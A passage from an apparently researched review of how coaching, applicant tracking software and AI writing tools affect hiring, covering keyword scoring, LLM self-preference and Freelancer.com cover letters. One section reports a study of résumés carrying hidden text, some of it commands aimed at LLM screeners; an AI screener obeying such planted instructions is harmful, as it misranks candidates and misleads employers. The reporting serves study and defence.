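A situational judgment test might ask an applicant to choose how to respond to a patient who refuses treatment. Such tests look easier to coach than a mathematics test because a coach can explain what kind of answer the examiners prefer. *The effects of coaching on situational judgment tests in high-stakes selection* (Lievens, Buyse and colleagues, 2012) estimated that coaching raised scores on one such test by about half a standard deviation, after adjusting for self-selection in several ways. Stemig and colleagues quote a figure of 0.59 from the same work, for applicants to Belgian medical schools who had failed the entrance exam once, paid for coaching and tried again.

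Coaching affects these tests differently. Stemig and colleagues also describe an experiment in which coaches imitated commercial courses for two tests. Scores on one rose by 0.24 standard deviations, but on the other, coached students scored 0.22 standard deviations lower than the control group.

Stemig and colleagues surveyed 1,085 people taking the Belgian exam for the first time in 2008. The table compares the scores of applicants who used each kind of preparation with those of applicants who didn't.

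| Preparation | Share who used it | Difference in score (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Free information session at a university | 41% | 0.51 |
| Free exercises in the official brochure | 69% | 0.39 |
| Paid website | 18% | 0.16 |
| Help from friends or family | 40% | 0.12 |
| Free websites | 36% | 0.07 |
| Books | 20% | −0.01 |
| Paid tutor | 8% | −0.19 |

The free official help was associated with the largest gains. After controls for parents' education and school results, the gain was still 0.46 for the information sessions and 0.37 for the brochure. Both explained the test and offered practice on realistic questions. The figure for tutors comes from only 78 applicants and could easily be due to chance, so it suggests that tutoring had no visible benefit, not that it did harm. Weaker applicants may have been more likely to hire tutors, although the controls hardly changed the result.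 Stemig and colleagues point out that anyone can claim to be a tutor. They also suggest that applicants in the earlier study gained so much from paid coaching because failing once had made them pay attention.

There is much less evidence on whether the scores predict later performance. Stemig and colleagues could compare test scores with later grades in interpersonal skills courses for only 154 admitted students. The correlation was 0.169, and 0.153 after they controlled for coaching. If coaching had badly distorted the scores, controlling for it should have strengthened the correlation, so the small fall is mildly reassuring. But the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval for the first figure runs from about 0.01 to 0.32. The true correlation could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate, and the data cannot show whether coaching changed it within that range.

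Another problem is that all 154 students had passed an exam that only about 30% of applicants pass. If coaching lifted a weak applicant over the pass mark, she may be among the 154, but the better applicant whose place she took is not, so nobody can compare the two.

Stemig and colleagues also concluded that most of the coaching had not improved students' interpersonal skills. Higher scores without better skills would normally mean the scores were inflated, but this conclusion is based on the same small group. Students who had attended an information session later earned grades about a third of a standard deviation higher than those who hadn't, with other preparation and background held constant, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The sessions may have taught something useful, or attracted students who would have done well anyway.

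### Who gets the coaching

Critics of admissions tests have long feared that rich families can buy higher scores. In Belgium, medical school applicants were slightly more likely to hire a tutor if their parents were better educated, and slightly less likely if they expected their studies to strain their finances. The tutors didn't seem to help, so these differences probably had little effect on who got in.

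The free sessions may have mattered more, because they were the most effective preparation on offer. Applicants with better-educated parents also attended them more often, as did those with stronger school records, so making good coaching free doesn't guarantee that it reaches the applicants who need it most. Even retaking the same test helps some people more than others. In Van Iddekinge and colleagues' study, women improved by 1.23 standard deviations and men by 0.82, and candidates in their twenties and thirties improved more than older ones.

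Once coaching is common, applicants may feel they have to buy it whether or not it works. The share of Israeli entrance-test takers who took a preparation course rose from 1% in 1984 to 77% in 1996. When that many people take a course, it gives an applicant no advantage over most of her rivals, but skipping it could leave her a quarter of a standard deviation behind them. In 2014 the College Board responded to the same worry by announcing free SAT practice with Khan Academy, an online education provider.

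### Coaching and faking in interviews

Interview coaching also works. *The effect of coaching interviewees on subsequent interview performance* (Tross and Maurer, 2008) reports an experiment with 144 people. Some got only an introduction, others were told more about the interview, and a third group got practice as well. Interviewers gave higher ratings to people who had received fuller coaching, partly because those people knew more about how to be interviewed.

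Coaching can also make interviews more informative. Maurer, Solamon and Lippstreu (2008), in *How does coaching interviewees affect the validity of a structured interview?*, studied 146 people who already worked in public safety jobs. A panel asked them how they would handle hypothetical situations, and the scores predicted performance better among coached interviewees than among uncoached ones. The coaches taught people to concentrate on the interview's content and convey it accurately, and avoided tricks for manipulating the score. The result is good evidence for that kind of coaching, but a commercial coach who is paid when clients get job offers may well teach the tricks too.

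Applicants can lie or exaggerate without a coach. *Tell me sweet little lies* (Buehl, Melchers and colleagues, 2018) cites one survey in which 81% of job applicants admitted to at least one lie in their last interview, and another in which over 90% of student job seekers reported some form of faking, which can include exaggeration. Interviewers are poor at spotting faking, and experienced ones are no better than beginners.

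To test how this affects prediction, Buehl and colleagues interviewed 111 German psychology students twice, at least ten days apart and in varying order. In one interview, a master's student met them in a departmental kitchen and asked them to answer honestly. In the other, a faculty member interviewed them in a conference room as if they were applying to an attractive master's programme, and the top 5% were promised 50 euros. Average ratings on a five-point scale rose from 3.20 in the honest interview to 3.62 in the simulated admissions interview. That gain is well over one standard deviation, far more than most test coaching achieves.

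The competitive interview predicted students' grades better than the honest one did, with a correlation of 0.34 rather than 0.15. It was worse at predicting citizenship behaviour, such as encouraging fellow students when they feel low, where the correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.13. Ratings were also closer together in the competitive interview, so this is another case where scores became more informative about ability despite being compressed.

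Buehl and colleagues attribute the better prediction of grades to the mental effort that faking takes. An applicant has to work out what a question is meant to test, invent a suitable answer within seconds and keep it consistent with what the interviewer already knows. Cleverer students should be better at this, and they did improve slightly more, though the correlation was only 0.18. Citizenship depends more on personality, and almost any applicant competing for a place can sound like a helpful colleague.

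Both findings should be discounted somewhat. Students rated their own citizenship, so the 0.51 partly reflects how well one honest self-description matches another. Buehl and colleagues treat the competitive interview as a test of faking, but they told students to make the best impression they could and didn't ask them to lie. The students' own reports of faking rose only from 1.3 to 2.2 on a five-point scale. Some of the improvement probably came from trying harder, which also helps students get good grades.

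### What carries over to AI

A chatbot can do much of what the best human coaching did. It can explain an unfamiliar format, set practice questions and prompt an applicant for a relevant example, at any hour and for little or no money. In the GRE and public safety studies, such help was associated with better prediction. The Belgian experience suggests that well-prepared applicants may still make more use of this help.

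The reassuring results on validity are harder to apply to AI coaching. Almost all of them come from tests and interviews that candidates completed without their coach. Candidates had to remember the advice and apply it alone, so their gains were limited and depended partly on their own ability. Clever students were better at faking answers because they had to do it themselves. If AI produces the answer, the candidate's memory and ability no longer limit the gain.

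When coaching raises scores without improving what the test is meant to measure, the harm to predictive validity grows roughly with the square of the gain. A gain of a quarter of a standard deviation, given to a random half of applicants, lowered a validity of 0.50 only to 0.496. A gain of one standard deviation would lower it to about 0.45, and a gain of two would lower it to 0.35. Human coaches rarely produced the larger gains on a supervised test, so their record is little guide to what would happen if AI did.

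These studies are an even weaker guide to cover letters, which applicants have always written unsupervised. An applicant could pay a consultant to write the whole letter, and none of the studies measured how that affected recruiters' judgment.

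## Keyword matching and AI ranking in résumé screening

Many large employers run applications through an applicant tracking system (ATS) before a recruiter reads them. This software stores, searches and sometimes ranks applications. When it ranks them, applicants have to rank well in the software and also persuade the recruiter, and they can now use AI tools designed to help with both.

### What an ATS does

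When the graduate who wants to be an operations analyst uploads her résumé, the ATS first parses it, which means extracting the text and sorting it into fields such as employers, dates, degrees and skills. The application form may also include knockout questions, such as whether she can legally work in the country. A wrong answer can end the application automatically, and such questions cause most automatic rejections, according to the vendor blog EchoApply.

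The recruiter can then search the stored profiles for a term such as "SQL", a language for querying databases, and see only the applicants who mention it. Some systems also score each résumé against the job post and list the highest-scoring ones first. The scoring may use simple word matching or an LLM.

Recruiters normally have formal authority over whom to interview, but as Roy, Majumdar and Deb point out in *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), the software can still influence which applications get attention.

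### Does software reject most résumés?

There is no good evidence for the claim, often repeated to job seekers, that software rejects 75% of résumés before anyone sees them. According to Fortune (2014), the number probably came from a study by Preptel, a job search services firm. Christine Assaf, a human resources consultant, later traced it to the same firm, which had closed in 2013. According to HiringThing's *Applicant Tracking Systems Aren't Excluding Job Applicants*, there seems to have been no study behind it. Assaf, quoted in UC San Diego's careers advice (2022), had never seen an applicant tracking system reject anyone for missing keywords.

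The best-known attempt to check the claim, Enhancv's *The 75% ATS Rejection Myth Shattered* (2026), reports interviews with only 25 US recruiters, 92% of whom said their ATS does not automatically reject résumés. Even if these recruiters were a random sample, as many as a quarter of all US recruiters could have systems that do. Enhancv sells career tools, though, so it would probably profit more from finding that automatic rejection is common.

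A résumé can also go unread without any automatic rejection. BetaNews' *Study debunks viral claim that AI filters out most job applicants* adds that many of the recruiters read applications in order of arrival and often pause a posting once they have enough applicants. Where the ATS ranks applicants, recruiters may read only the top of the list. The University of Kentucky's *Yes, Virginia, ATS do reject candidates based on the keywords* (2024) reasonably calls this rejection by the ATS, since a low score has the same effect as being rejected.

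Employers may not realise how much they leave to software. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Its main finding, quoted by Chambers and Partners, was that many were "likely relying on solely automated decisions" for part of their recruitment. Most had thought that their tools only supported human decisions, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The ICO notes that the employers took part voluntarily and that it did not audit them, so the finding is weak evidence of how common the problem is. *An AI Trust Crisis* (2025), a survey by the hiring software company Greenhouse, found that only 21% of US recruiters were very confident that their systems weren't rejecting qualified candidates.

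The 75% figure is therefore unsupported, but applicants are right to think that a ranking score can matter.

### How a matching score works

A simple matching score treats a text as a list of word counts and ignores word order. The classic method is TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency, which gives rare terms more weight. One common version multiplies a term's count in a document by the logarithm of *N*/*n*, where *N* is the number of documents in the collection and *n* is the number that contain the term. In a pile of 200 résumés, a term that appears in 100 of them gets a weight of 0.69 per mention, one that appears in only ten gets 3.0, and one that appears in all of them gets 0.

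The job post and the résumé each become a vector, which is a list of numbers with one entry per term. Cosine similarity then measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction:

similarity = (*j* · *r*) / (|*j*| × |*r*|)

Here *j* is the job post's vector and *r* is the résumé's. To get *j* · *r*, the software multiplies the two entries for each term and adds the products. Each vector's length, |*j*| or |*r*|, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The similarity is 0 if the texts share no terms and 1 if they use the same terms in the same proportions.

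Suppose the analyst job post lists SQL, Excel, inventory management and forecasting, and the software counts only these four terms, with equal weight. The post's vector is (1, 1, 1, 1), with a length of 2. The graduate's résumé includes SQL and Excel, so its vector is (1, 1, 0, 0), with a length of √2, or about 1.41. The similarity is 2 / (2 × 1.41), or about 0.71.

She also managed stock in her summer job, but she calls this "stock control" on her résumé. She has never done forecasting. The table shows her score after different edits.

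| Version of the résumé | Terms matched | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 0.71 |
| "Stock control" becomes "inventory management" | 3 | 0.87 |
| False claim of forecasting added instead | 3 | 0.87 |
| Both edits | 4 | 1.00 |

Renaming her real skill lets the recruiter find experience she has, while the false claim inflates her score. Either edit alone gives a score of 0.87. An AI résumé optimizer compares a résumé with a job post and suggests or inserts missing terms, which raises the score whether or not the terms are accurate. A careful tool would ask whether she had ever done any forecasting, but asking would not improve the results of a tool judged only by the matching score.

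When software weights terms by rarity, falsely claiming a rare skill can raise the score more than falsely claiming a common one. The highest weights go to the terms that the fewest applicants mention, often because few of them have the skill. If the software counts every term in the résumé, true but irrelevant experience also lowers the score. Two extra terms from a café job, weighted the same as the others, would cut the graduate's original score from 0.71 to 0.50, and she could restore it by deleting the job.

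Newer systems often compare embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, so "stock control" and "inventory management" count as nearly the same. If they counted as exactly the same, the graduate's honest résumé would score 0.87 without renaming the skill. Adding the false claim would still raise her score to 1.00. Better matching software therefore removes the need to reword real skills, but applicants can still raise their scores by making false claims.

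TF-IDF also did badly at picking the stronger candidate in Chen and Xiao's *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026). They created 102 fictional candidates for 17 occupations, some clearly better qualified than others. TF-IDF scored the better-qualified candidate higher in only 48% of comparisons. Ties counted as failures, so this isn't necessarily worse than guessing, but an employer could hardly rely on it.

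### Hidden text

Some résumés contain text that software can read but people can't see. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 résumés held by hireEZ, a recruitment software company, for such text and flagged 2,030, or about 1%. Over 90% of the flagged résumés used hidden text for keyword optimization, such as listing skills, rather than for commands to an AI system.

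In the dataset that goes back to 2019, the share rose from 0.6–0.8% to about 1.2% in 2024, then fell to 0.67% by late 2025. Zhang and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound, but their checks suggest that about 14% of the flags were false alarms, so the true share could be lower. They did not test whether hidden text helps applicants. One of the researchers says in Kingery's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (2026) that some applicants may not know the text is there because they used a template that contained it.

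Companies that sell hiring services report much higher rates. In Greenhouse's survey, 41% of 1,200 US job seekers said they had used hidden text to get past AI filters. ManpowerGroup, a staffing firm, finds hidden text in about 10% of the résumés it scans with AI, according to The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it*. But the same article reports that Greenhouse's estimate from real résumés is also 1%.

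The survey measured the share of applicants who had ever used hidden text, while the other figures are shares of résumés. But a 1% rate among résumés would mean that the 41% of applicants who reported using it did so in only about one application in 40, which seems unlikely for people who think it works. Some respondents probably took the question to mean ordinary keyword edits. ManpowerGroup's figure may include harmless hidden text left over from formatting, which Zhang and colleagues tried to exclude.

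### Ranking by language models

An LLM can recognise that two differently worded résumés describe the same skill, but its judgment depends on how the employer asks for it. Roy and colleagues tested four LLMs on 210 résumés for 14 jobs. Numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than pass/fail decisions did. When the models compared two résumés, their choice depended partly on which came first.

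A résumé's wording and format can also affect how AI ranks it. Chen and Xiao rewrote their fictional résumés in several ways without changing the qualifications, for example by polishing the prose or turning bullet points into paragraphs. The most accurate model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored the better candidate higher in 78% of comparisons between original or rewritten résumés, far more often than TF-IDF did. But the rewriting changed about 30% of its pairwise results, and the figure ranged from 29% to 46% across all the LLMs in the main comparison.

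These percentages probably overstate the problem for a good screening system in late 2026. Chen and Xiao tested small open models, much weaker than the best now available. In a fifth of the pairs, the candidates were equally qualified, so a changed result did no harm. They also counted a result as changed even if the rewriting only created or broke a tie.

### Models that favour their own writing

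An applicant's choice of AI tool could also affect her ranking. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 human-written résumés from before LLMs were in wide use. They removed each opening summary and had several LLMs each write a replacement based on the rest of the résumé. Each LLM then chose between its own summary and the human one, without seeing the rest of the résumé or a job post.

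Nearly all the models usually chose their own summaries over the human-written ones. Xu and colleagues measure this bias as the difference between how often a model chose its own text and how often it chose the alternative. After they controlled for measurable features of the writing, such as length and tone, the larger models had a bias of between 67 and 82 percentage points. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had the largest. Its 82-point gap means that it chose its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one about 9%.

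Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlists for 24 occupations. Each pool contained two résumés for each of five candidates, one with a summary written by a human and one with a summary written by the evaluating model. The model then picked four of the ten résumés. Depending on the occupation, the versions with AI summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist. The gap was widest in fields such as sales and accounting.

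Both versions described the same person, so the advantage came from the tool, not merit. An applicant usually doesn't know which model an employer uses, so she gets this advantage mostly by luck. For the employer, it adds noise to the ranking because the boost is uneven and unrelated to ability.

### Is it really self-preference?

A model might choose its own summary because that summary is better. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, a 2026 paper, warns that simple win rates cannot separate bias from better writing. Xu and colleagues tried to separate the two by using their statistical controls and asking 18 people to judge some of the pairs. The models still chose their own summaries over human-written ones that people had rated higher.

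The summaries may also have differed in content. In one example from the study, the human summary describes the applicant's attitude and problem-solving, while several AI versions add her degree and her two languages. An evaluator that sees only the summary learns more about her from those versions. Xu and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the test with models that only revised the human summaries. The bias was generally smaller but still large for most models.

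Another possibility is that the models favour AI writing in general. GPT-4o chose DeepSeek-V3's summaries more often than its own. The models' preference for their own writing was generally much weaker and less consistent against other models' writing than against human writing. Applicants who use no AI may therefore be at a greater disadvantage than those who use a different model from the employer's.

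Research outside hiring also suggests that earlier studies exaggerated self-preference. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) repeated four of these studies, on tasks such as mathematics, coding and summarizing news. They measured how likely a model was to choose its own answer when it was worse than a rival's, and compared this with how likely it was to choose an equally bad answer from another model. The evaluators' general difficulty in judging such cases explained about 90% of the apparent self-preference, and only about half of the earlier results remained statistically significant.

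This criticism applies only partly to Xu and colleagues, because an evaluator that guessed would choose its own summary about half the time, not 91%. The comparison Roytburg and colleagues recommend would still be useful. It would show whether GPT-4o favours its own summaries over human ones more than it favours another model's over human ones. Researchers also disagree about the cause of any real self-preference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes two rival explanations. Models may recognise their own text, or they may simply favour familiar text, meaning text they find easy to predict.

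### A test with newer models and full CVs

In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) studied cover letters under more realistic conditions. For each of ten jobs, eleven models wrote letters for 50 candidates, and nine of the models scored the letters from 1 to 10. The evaluators saw the job post and the letter, with or without the candidate's CV.

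The choice of writing model mattered much less once the evaluators saw the CV. The largest average advantage for any writer fell from 0.45 points to 0.12. Self-preference was also small. It was highest for DeepSeek V4 Flash, at 0.22 points, and almost zero for Claude Haiku 4.5. By comparison, strong and moderate candidates differed by an average of 2.25 points on their CVs alone. The shortlists of Xu and colleagues probably exaggerate the practical effect, because they contained human and AI versions of the same candidates, so the model had little except style to base its choice on.

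Some people could still miss out on an interview because of the tool they chose. In the worst case Pagan and colleagues examined, the 25 strongest candidates all used a small model that runs on a laptop, and the 25 weaker ones all used DeepSeek V3.2. About 1.8 of the strong candidates lost their place in the top half because of this difference. Roughly two of the 25 lost theirs even when everyone used the same model. Real applicants would rarely split so neatly, so the usual effect should be smaller. Pagan and colleagues worry that poorer applicants will have to rely on small local models, but most people who can't pay can use a free chatbot instead.

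The study included no human letters, so it doesn't show how people who write without AI would fare. Its results do suggest that self-recognition plays little part in the score differences between models, because measurable features of the text explained the scores almost as well as the identity of the writing model did. When the evaluators saw only the letter, the most rewarded feature by far was the letter's similarity to the job post, measured by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Employers who replace keyword matching with an LLM may therefore still reward applicants for repeating the job post, though less literally.

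### Reducing the bias

Xu and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, they told the evaluator to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text. In the other, they took a majority vote among the evaluator and two small models that showed little self-preference. The table shows the bias in percentage points.

| Evaluator | No remedy | Instruction | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 |
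| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 79 | 30 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 |

The vote looks more effective, but Xu and colleagues measured only its effect on bias, not on accuracy. Replacing the two small models with coin flips would also have halved the bias, from 82 points to 41 for GPT-4o, but it would have halved any justified preference for better candidates as well. The researchers' analysis could explain almost none of the smallest model's choices, so its vote may have been close to random.

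Giving the evaluator the whole CV is a more promising remedy because it adds information about the candidate. In the tests by Pagan and colleagues, this made most evaluators less sensitive to which model had written the letter. Gemini 3.5 Flash went from the least neutral evaluator to the most neutral, but DeepSeek V3.2 became considerably more biased, so an employer would need to test the model it uses.

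## AI writing help narrows the differences between cover letters

Screening software rewards matching words, but a person usually makes the final choice and may react differently to an AI-written letter. Researchers have tested writing help in two online job markets and in an experiment with students in the Netherlands. In all three settings, the help improved weak writing most, narrowing the gap between strong and weak writers. The researchers disagree about how much this matters, partly because employers can value good writing for two reasons.

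### Two reasons to value good writing

*Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) describes an experiment run in June and July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. Of 480,948 people who began registering on a large online job market, a random half got software that checked their profile, which serves as a résumé there. The software underlined likely errors and suggested corrections, but it couldn't write text of its own. About 195,000 of the 480,948 completed a profile and had it approved.

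People with the software made 5% fewer errors per word, and weaker writers improved most. In their first month, 3.3% of people with the software found work, compared with 3.1% of those without it, a relative increase of 8% (95% confidence interval 3% to 13%). Among people who found hourly jobs, those with the software also earned 10% more per hour, although they hadn't asked for more. Wiles and colleagues infer that the help changed which people got hired.

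The researchers consider two possible explanations for the extra hires. In what they call the signalling view, employers take a well-written résumé as a sign of ability. Software that improves everyone's writing would mislead them, and they would later be disappointed with the people they hired. In the clarity view, good writing only makes an applicant's real skills easier to see, so help with it should leave employers no worse off.

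Both views predict more hires, but they differ on what employers would think of the workers afterwards. Employers privately rated workers who had the software at 8.56 out of 10 on average and the others at 8.63, a difference that chance could easily produce. They were also equally likely to rehire workers from either group.

Wiles and colleagues explain this with a model that, unlike Spence's, assumes writing well is no easier for better workers. Suppose 100 people apply, half of them strong workers worth 2 to an employer and half weak workers worth 1. Only 20 of the strong workers write clear résumés, and employers pay them 2. Employers can't tell the other 80 applicants apart, so they pay each the group's average value, about 1.38. Writing help then lets another 20 strong workers make their skills clear. Their pay rises to 2, while pay for the remaining 60 falls to about 1.17 because only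 ten of them are strong. In both cases, employers pay what workers are worth on average, so they have no reason to be disappointed.

The model assumes that a weak worker can't produce a convincing résumé even with help. This is reasonable for a grammar checker, but a chatbot can write one for almost anybody. If it helped 20 of the weak workers this way, the clear résumés would come from 40 strong workers and 20 weak ones, worth 1.67 on average, and employers who kept paying 2 would be overpaying.

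The ratings are also weaker evidence for the clarity view than they seem. Employers would have hired most of these workers without the software, and only about one in 14 was an extra hire. If the software made no difference to the ratings of the rest, the averages imply that the extra hires scored about 7.6, a full point lower, though the margin of error allows anything from about 5.4 to 9.8. Wiles and colleagues calculate a chance of just under 10% that the extra hires were at least a standard deviation (2.4 points) worse. Employers were no less satisfied overall, but it remains unclear how satisfied they were with the people they hired because of the help.

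### One-click letters on Freelancer.com

On April 19, 2023, Freelancer.com launched its AI Bid Writer, which drafts a cover letter from the job post and the worker's profile with one click. Cui and colleagues studied 5.8 million bids for web programming and internet marketing jobs between January and September of that year. Each bid consisted of an asking price and a short letter. Only workers on the more expensive membership plans had the tool, so the researchers could compare them with everyone else. Nearly two-thirds of those with access tried it, and it drafted about 17% of all letters sent after the launch.

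Access to the tool raised tailoring, measured with TF-IDF, by 0.16 standard deviations. This average includes the many letters that workers with access wrote without the tool. Using the tool raised a letter's tailoring by an estimated 1.31 standard deviations. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month before the tool's launch, so the estimates rest on the assumption that GPT-4's effect on letters had settled by then.

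Weaker writers gained more from access to the tool. A worker whose earlier letters were one standard deviation more tailored than average gained about half as much as an average worker, and at two standard deviations the estimated gain is roughly zero. Some of this may be regression to the mean, because the analysis doesn't track how strong and weak writers without the tool changed over the same months. But the pattern matches the harmful case in Cowgill and colleagues' model, in which the weakest applicants gain most from AI.

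The letters as a whole became more varied in how closely they matched the job post. The standard deviation of tailoring was 0.135 before the launch and 0.164 over the whole period, so it must have been above 0.164 afterwards. Galdin and Silbert (2025) found the same on the same platform in *Making Talk Cheap*, a study of 2.7 million applications for coding jobs between 2021 and mid-2024. They had an LLM score a large share of the letters from 0 to 18, mainly on how specifically they responded to the job post. The standard deviation of the scores rose from 3.0 before ChatGPT to 4.6 in the last months of the study.

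The greater spread probably comes from uneven use of AI. Letters written with the platform's tool scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for letters before ChatGPT, and many workers still wrote without the tool. A difference between two letters that might once have shown an employer which applicant was more diligent may now show which one used the tool.

### Letters as evidence of effort

Before LLMs, a good letter on Freelancer.com was mostly evidence of effort, though not much effort. Galdin and Silbert found that workers applied, on average, less than a minute and a half after first clicking on a job post. Still, when the same worker took longer, her letter was usually more tailored. Workers who spent more time also tended to do better work. Among those who got the job, doubling the time spent on the application was associated with about a three-percentage-point higher chance of finishing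 with a five-star rating.

For letters written with the AI tool, the relationship between time and tailoring reversed, so workers who took longer sent slightly less tailored letters. Time spent on an application still predicted five-star work almost as well after ChatGPT as before, but employers could no longer identify diligent applicants by their letters.

Cui and colleagues found that workers sent more than three-quarters of the AI drafts within a minute of clicking the button. Those who had written more tailored letters before the launch spent somewhat longer on their drafts. When a worker spent about three minutes more than usual on a draft, her chance of a job offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, a large difference given that only 0.44% of AI-assisted bids won the job.

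Extra editing time went with less tailoring in one study and more job offers in the other, which seems odd. Workers may have replaced sentences that echoed the job post with something more useful to the employer, such as an example of similar work. They may also have spent longer on jobs that suited them, in which case the editing itself might have achieved little. For this sort of reason, Cui and colleagues warn against treating the link as causal.

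### How employers reacted

Galdin and Silbert estimate that, before ChatGPT, a letter one standard deviation better improved a worker's chances with employers as much as lowering her bid by $26, on jobs where bids ranged from $30 to $250. By spring 2024, the same improvement was worth $15. The researchers also scored different qualities of the letters separately. Before ChatGPT, signs that the applicant had read the specific job post were worth $27, while general qualities such as correct English, relevant skills and a professional tone were worth $7. Polish alone, the main thing a grammar checker provides, seems to have mattered little to these employers.

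Cui and colleagues studied callbacks, which on this platform are private messages from the employer. Before the AI Bid Writer launched, a letter one standard deviation more tailored was about half a percentage point more likely to get a callback, on a base of around 7%. After the launch, this advantage fell by 52%, to about a quarter of a point, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. The share of the variation in callbacks that tailoring explained also fell, by 64%, even though the letters now varied more, which could have offset the weaker link.

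The AI Bid Writer was probably not the only cause. Every employer on the platform could receive AI-written letters after the launch, so there is no group of unaffected employers for comparison. In Galdin and Silbert's longer series, the decline began before the launch. Before ChatGPT, an applicant whose letter scored three points higher had a 30% to 40% better chance of winning the job, if the employer considered the letter. This advantage started to shrink after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and fell to about 10% after the platform launched its own tool. The 52% drop therefore probably started from a level that had already fallen.

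Employers also discounted letters written without the platform's tool. The link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 36% for those letters, compared with 70% for letters the tool had drafted. Some honest effort probably went unrewarded, although an unknown share of the applicants who didn't use the tool had used ChatGPT. The larger fall for the tool's letters suggests that employers recognised some of them. An average job drew about 50 bids, so an employer could have noticed that several letters followed the same pattern.

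The link weakened more among experienced employers. It roughly halved among those who had hired someone on the platform in the months before the launch and fell by 28% among the others. The experienced employers probably remembered what letters used to look like and noticed that good ones had become common. They are less likely to have learned from a series of bad hires, because few employers hire often enough on Freelancer.com to do so.

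Employers gave more weight to reputation instead. The platform scores each worker on past jobs and reviews, and the link between this score and callbacks grew by 22%. The score's link with the final offer did not change noticeably, so the shift affected whom employers contacted more than whom they chose. Because the score also determines the order in which employers see the bids, part of the 22% could come from employers reading less far down the list rather than deliberately trusting reviews over letters. Either way, newcomers without reviews are at a disadvantage.

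Workers with access to the AI tool gained little from it. Access raised their chance of a callback by an estimated 5%, but Cui and colleagues do not consider this result robust because small changes in the assumptions can eliminate it.

### Did employers end up with worse workers?

A weaker link between letters and callbacks shows that employers relied less on letters, but not that they hired worse people. If tailored letters no longer came from better workers, employers were right to ignore the letters, and those who could learn much the same from reviews may have lost little.

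Galdin and Silbert used data on completed jobs to test whether better cover letters predicted better work. Before ChatGPT, a hired worker whose letter was one standard deviation better was about five percentage points more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. By 2024, that difference was close to zero. The later sample has only 1,659 hires, but the drop is too large to attribute to chance. Letters had therefore become much weaker evidence of how well a worker would do the job, and employers were right to give them less weight.

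Whether hiring got worse overall depends on how well other evidence made up for the loss. Cui and colleagues found no visible change in the share of jobs that led to a callback, a hire or a finished project in the five months after the launch. Asking prices and winning bids also stayed flat. In Galdin and Silbert's longer data, the job completion rate after ChatGPT was 99% of its earlier level. These figures rule out a collapse, but completion is a weak measure of quality, since a mediocre website also counts as a finished project.

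Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before ChatGPT to estimate who would lose if letters became useless. In the model, each worker chooses a price and how much effort to put into her letter. Abler workers find this effort easier, as in Spence's theory. Employers weigh the price, the letter and visible facts such as reputation and country. The researchers couldn't observe ability, so they inferred it from each worker's price and effort, assuming that workers choose both sensibly.

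By these estimates, an employer would pay $52 more for a worker whose ability was one standard deviation higher. Letter quality had a correlation of 0.55 with ability, while reputation and the other visible facts explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. When Galdin and Silbert simulated the same market without letters, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. The changes also depended on the worker's cost of doing the job, such as the value of her time.

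| Ability | Lowest fifth of costs | Highest fifth of costs |
|---|---|---|
| Top fifth | −15% | −24% |
| Bottom fifth | +14% | +39% |

Able workers with high costs lose most, because they can't compete on price and can no longer use a good letter to justify a higher bid. More able workers in this market tend to have somewhat higher costs, so competition on price favours weaker workers. The average winning bid falls by 5%, which roughly compensates employers for hiring less able workers. Employers are less than 1% better off, workers are 4% worse off, and the total value of the market falls by 1%.

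These numbers describe a simulated market in which employers learn nothing from cover letters. Freelancer.com hadn't become that market by 2024, since employers there still valued a good letter at $15. The simulation also keeps everything else as it was before ChatGPT, and "ability" in the model means only the part of ability that a letter could reveal. Galdin and Silbert can't tell whether employers preferred workers with good reputations because of their skill or for other reasons, so the top fifth in the simulation may not be the best programmers on the platform.

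The simulation is still compatible with most of what Cui and colleagues observed. It predicts that the share of jobs leading to a hire falls by only about 1.5%, which would be hard to see in their charts. They also had no measure of ability, so they could not have detected a change in how able the hired workers were. The predicted 5% fall in winning bids is harder to reconcile with the flat prices they found. In Galdin and Silbert's own data, winning bids were 4.6% lower after ChatGPT's release than before, but that comparison covers three and a half years, and many other things could have lowered prices in that time. The simulation is most useful as an estimate of how much hiring outcomes depended on letters before ChatGPT.

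### Students applying for a first job

Freelance jobs are small and reviews of freelancers are plentiful, but a graduate applying for a first full-time job has no such record, so her cover letter might matter more. Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues tested this in *Labor Market Signals* in spring 2024 with 137 job-seeking students who were about to graduate from two Dutch universities. Each had an hour to write a cover letter for an entry-level job at Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. The three best letters won cash prizes, and recruiters could ask to meet strong candidates.

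Randomly chosen students could use the free GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT and got a ten-minute guide to writing prompts. The rest had no access to AI. Two recruiters from the company graded each letter without knowing about the experiment. The table shows how much higher they graded the letters of students with ChatGPT.

| Part of the letter | Gain (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
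| Whole letter | 0.22 | −0.01 to 0.45 |
| Introduction | 0.25 | 0.02 to 0.49 |
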